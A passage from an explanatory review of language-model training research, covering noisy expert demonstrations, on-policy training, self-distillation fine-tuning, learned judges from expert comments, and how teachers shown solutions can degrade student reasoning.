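Foster and colleagues also assume that the demonstrations show the behavior that developers want. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop this assumption. They imagine an ideal expert $\pi^*$ whose choices sometimes give way to slips, drawn from a noise distribution $\nu$. If a slip occurs with probability $\eta$ at each step, the learner sees the policy:

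$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

The learner has to do as well as the ideal expert but observes only this noisy expert. Sriraman and colleagues give typos, small errors and inconsistencies as examples of the noise, and human writing fits this setup to the extent that its faults are of that kind.

When a writer makes a slip and carries on, the rest of the demonstration follows from the slip. Demonstrations without slips become very rare as length grows, so the data contains little of what the ideal expert would do late in an answer. On-policy training avoids this problem because the learner writes the text and the noisy expert only suggests a next token at each point, so a slip corrupts only one suggestion and never enters the text.

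Sriraman and colleagues prove that noise can multiply the bound on the learner's error by about $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$ with recorded demonstrations, but by only $(1-\eta)^{-2}$ with suggestions on the learner's own text. Both figures apply to an ideal expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. For answers of 500 tokens they come to:

| Slips per token | Demonstrations without a slip | Multiplier, recorded demonstrations | Multiplier, learner's own text |
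|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 1.7 | 1.002 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 155 | 1.02 |
| 2% | 0.004% | about 25,000 | 1.04 |

These are worst cases, and a typo in an ordinary paragraph rarely affects the next one. The experiments were also severe. In one, small models were trained to add 31 numbers and keep only the remainder after division by 7. The expert made errors on 20% of tokens, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. Neither SFT nor standard on-policy methods learned anything from this expert, while the variant that Sriraman and colleagues designed reached perfect accuracy. When the expert made no errors, SFT learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest.

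In one variant, the learner writes its most probable token at each step during training, instead of sampling as standard methods do. On grade-school mathematics, one version of this variant was the only method that taught the learner anything when the teacher's output was so random that it never got an answer right.

When the expert's error rate $\eta$ and the distribution of its errors are both unknown, the guarantee requires $\eta(1+\rho) < 1$, where $\rho$ is the highest probability that the noise assigns to any one token. If errors are spread evenly over ten wrong tokens, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the expert can be wrong up to about 91% of the time. If every error produces the same wrong token, $\rho$ is 1 and the expert has to be right more than half the time. On-policy training can therefore remove scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that most writers share.

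### Is it the practice that helps?

A common explanation for why on-policy training works is that the model sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that this applies to language models, which can't normally take back a token. The objection is weaker for reasoning models, which can write "Wait" and try another approach.

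They also point out that a model's own answers contain no new information about what people want. When a reward model scores those answers, the scores derive entirely from human judgments that the developers already had. They prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with such a reward model reaches the same policy as training directly on the judgments. Similarly, a simplified version of SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human answers to its own, makes the same updates on average as SFT.

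In practice the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize text, using the same human comparisons, starting model and DPO loss for both routes. One group of models trained directly on the comparisons. The other group wrote 25 summaries of each text and trained on the ones a reward model ranked best and worst. The second group's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

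Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can learn a simple judge from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that some simple judge would rate best. To test this, they chose tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when the score measured overlap with a particular human summary, which a judge could assess only by knowing that summary. Nearly tripling the number of texts the model practiced on made almost no difference.

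If this explanation is right, practice helps mainly because it lets a model learn from a good judge, and more practice with the same judge adds little. The experiments used preferences instead of demonstrations, though Swamy and colleagues expect the argument to apply to demonstrations too.

### A teacher that has read the demonstration

DAgger needs an expert who can label every step. A person can't do this for every token a model writes, but another model can. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token.

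Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, make the teacher from the student itself. Their method, which shares the name SDFT with Yang and colleagues' rewriting method, repeats four steps:

1. The student reads a question $x$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. The teacher, a copy of the student, reads the question, a demonstration $c$ and an instruction to respond in its own way. It then computes the probability of every possible next token at each point in the student's answer.
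3. A training step moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly toward the student's.

The loss is:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\bigr)\right]$$

Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method from this order of the divergence but found that the opposite order worked best in practice. The slow updates in the last step also matter, because a teacher that never changed gave worse results and one that was always identical to the student made training unstable.

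Suppose the demonstration is "It is Canberra" and the student begins with "The capital is". SFT would make "The" less likely. A teacher given the demonstration should still assign "The" a high probability, so training on the teacher's probabilities barely changes that word and instead corrects the next choice, between "Canberra" and "Sydney". Shenfeld and colleagues show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with an inferred reward, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and the student gives it 0.2, the reward is 1.56. If both give a word the same probability, the reward is zero.

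The method depends on the model being able to use a demonstration it has just read. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them after reading the matching demonstrations. Its behavior after reading them also stayed closer to the original model's than the behavior of a model trained by SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

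### New skills with less forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. On each task, SDFT achieved higher accuracy than SFT without significant loss on tests of general ability, while SFT caused substantial forgetting. When they trained one model on the three skills in turn, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, but with SFT, performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next.

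They also separated the effect of practice from the effect of the teacher by training the student on tool-use answers written by the teacher, much as in the rewriting methods. This worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than having the student write the answers. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) only partly supports these results. In its theoretical analysis, self-distillation and SFT differ little on a single task, so the main benefit of self-distillation would be retaining earlier skills.

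SDFT also helped when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, answered 31.2% of the medical questions correctly before training. SFT on answers without worked reasoning lowered its accuracy to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%. SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses by 9%.

Shenfeld and colleagues next taught Qwen about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. Some test questions were directly about these facts, and others relied on them indirectly, such as which countries required aid that year. SFT reached 80% on both kinds, while SDFT reached 89% on direct questions and 98% on indirect ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because SFT used only questions and answers while the SDFT teacher also had the source articles. When the teacher had the articles but not the answers, SDFT scored 75% on direct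 questions.

The method needs a fairly capable model. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT when the model had three billion parameters, but four points better at seven billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It took about four times as long as SFT. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, so that test is not evidence about faults peculiar to human writing.

### Comments instead of labels

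People can still take part in on-policy training if they judge whole answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), an expert comments on a sample of a model's answers, and a weaker model learns from the comments to judge answers. The first model then trains on the judge's scores. Optimizing for an imperfect judge eventually makes the answers worse in the expert's judgment, so the expert periodically comments on fresh answers, and the judge learns from the new comments too.

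Ye and Benton tested this on short stories by Qwen3 8B and on research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5, with stronger Claude models serving as the expert. The researchers first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. They then measured how much of the resulting improvement their methods could recover with fewer judgments.

| Model and task | How the judge learned | Improvement recovered | Reduction in expert judgments |
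|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Guidance in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Fine-tuning | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Qwen3 8B, stories | Fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3-fold |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plans | Guidance in its prompt | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10-fold |

For Haiku, a judge with no guidance from the expert already recovered 39% of the improvement, so putting guidance in the prompt added nothing. For Qwen, the unguided judge recovered only 8%.

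The expert's comments were more useful than the scores. A judge that learned only from the scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of every update. One that learned from the comments alone did as well as one that learned from both.

Human experts may be less consistent than a model, and they would still have a lot of work to do even with the savings. The story judge with guidance in its prompt needed about 3,000 judgments, which would take experts 500 hours at ten minutes each. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

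### Mismatches that survive practice

A self-teacher given the answer has information the student lacks, as a human annotator may. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 difficult mathematics problems, with and without a full solution, and counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in its responses.

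| | Right answers | Average length | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the solution | 30% | 13,054 tokens | 182.5 |
| With the solution | 98% | 1,873 tokens | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the guided ones. The model learned from the guided responses to write as if it had already seen the solution.

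On-policy training did not prevent this. When the student wrote its own responses and a teacher with the full solution corrected them, performance on the competition fell by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw a solution without the reasoning behind it. In chemistry, a similar method improved performance, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the narrower range of problems. A model needs doubt on new problems but not on familiar ones. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also found that the information given to the teacher strongly affects what the student learns, and that full solutions helped in some settings and hurt in another.

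A self-teacher can also encourage guessing about facts, as the earlier question with four possible answers shows. Suppose the teacher is shown the right answer but still says "I don't know" 10% of the time and gives each wrong answer a probability of 0.1%. If training minimizes KL(teacher, student), the student also says "I don't know" 10% of the time, as it would if it copied the annotators. If training minimizes KL(student, teacher), the student says it 78% of the time, because this heavily penalizes answers to which the teacher gives low probability. But a teacher that has just been shown the answer will probably hedge little. If it says "I don't know" only 0.1% of the time, the student says it only 3% of the time, even with KL(student, teacher).

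Differences in body and circumstances between teacher and learner can also persist. Christiano's block-stacking human would still recommend moving faster than the robot can, even if asked what to do in the robot's position. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar problem with text. Their student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text", although only the teacher had been given a text. The researchers suppressed the phrase by ignoring the first few tokens during training, but they call this a heuristic fix.

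Practice also can't teach a model a skill that it still lacks after reading an example. Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to turn a model that answered directly into one that reasoned step by step, because the method keeps the model close to the way it already writes.
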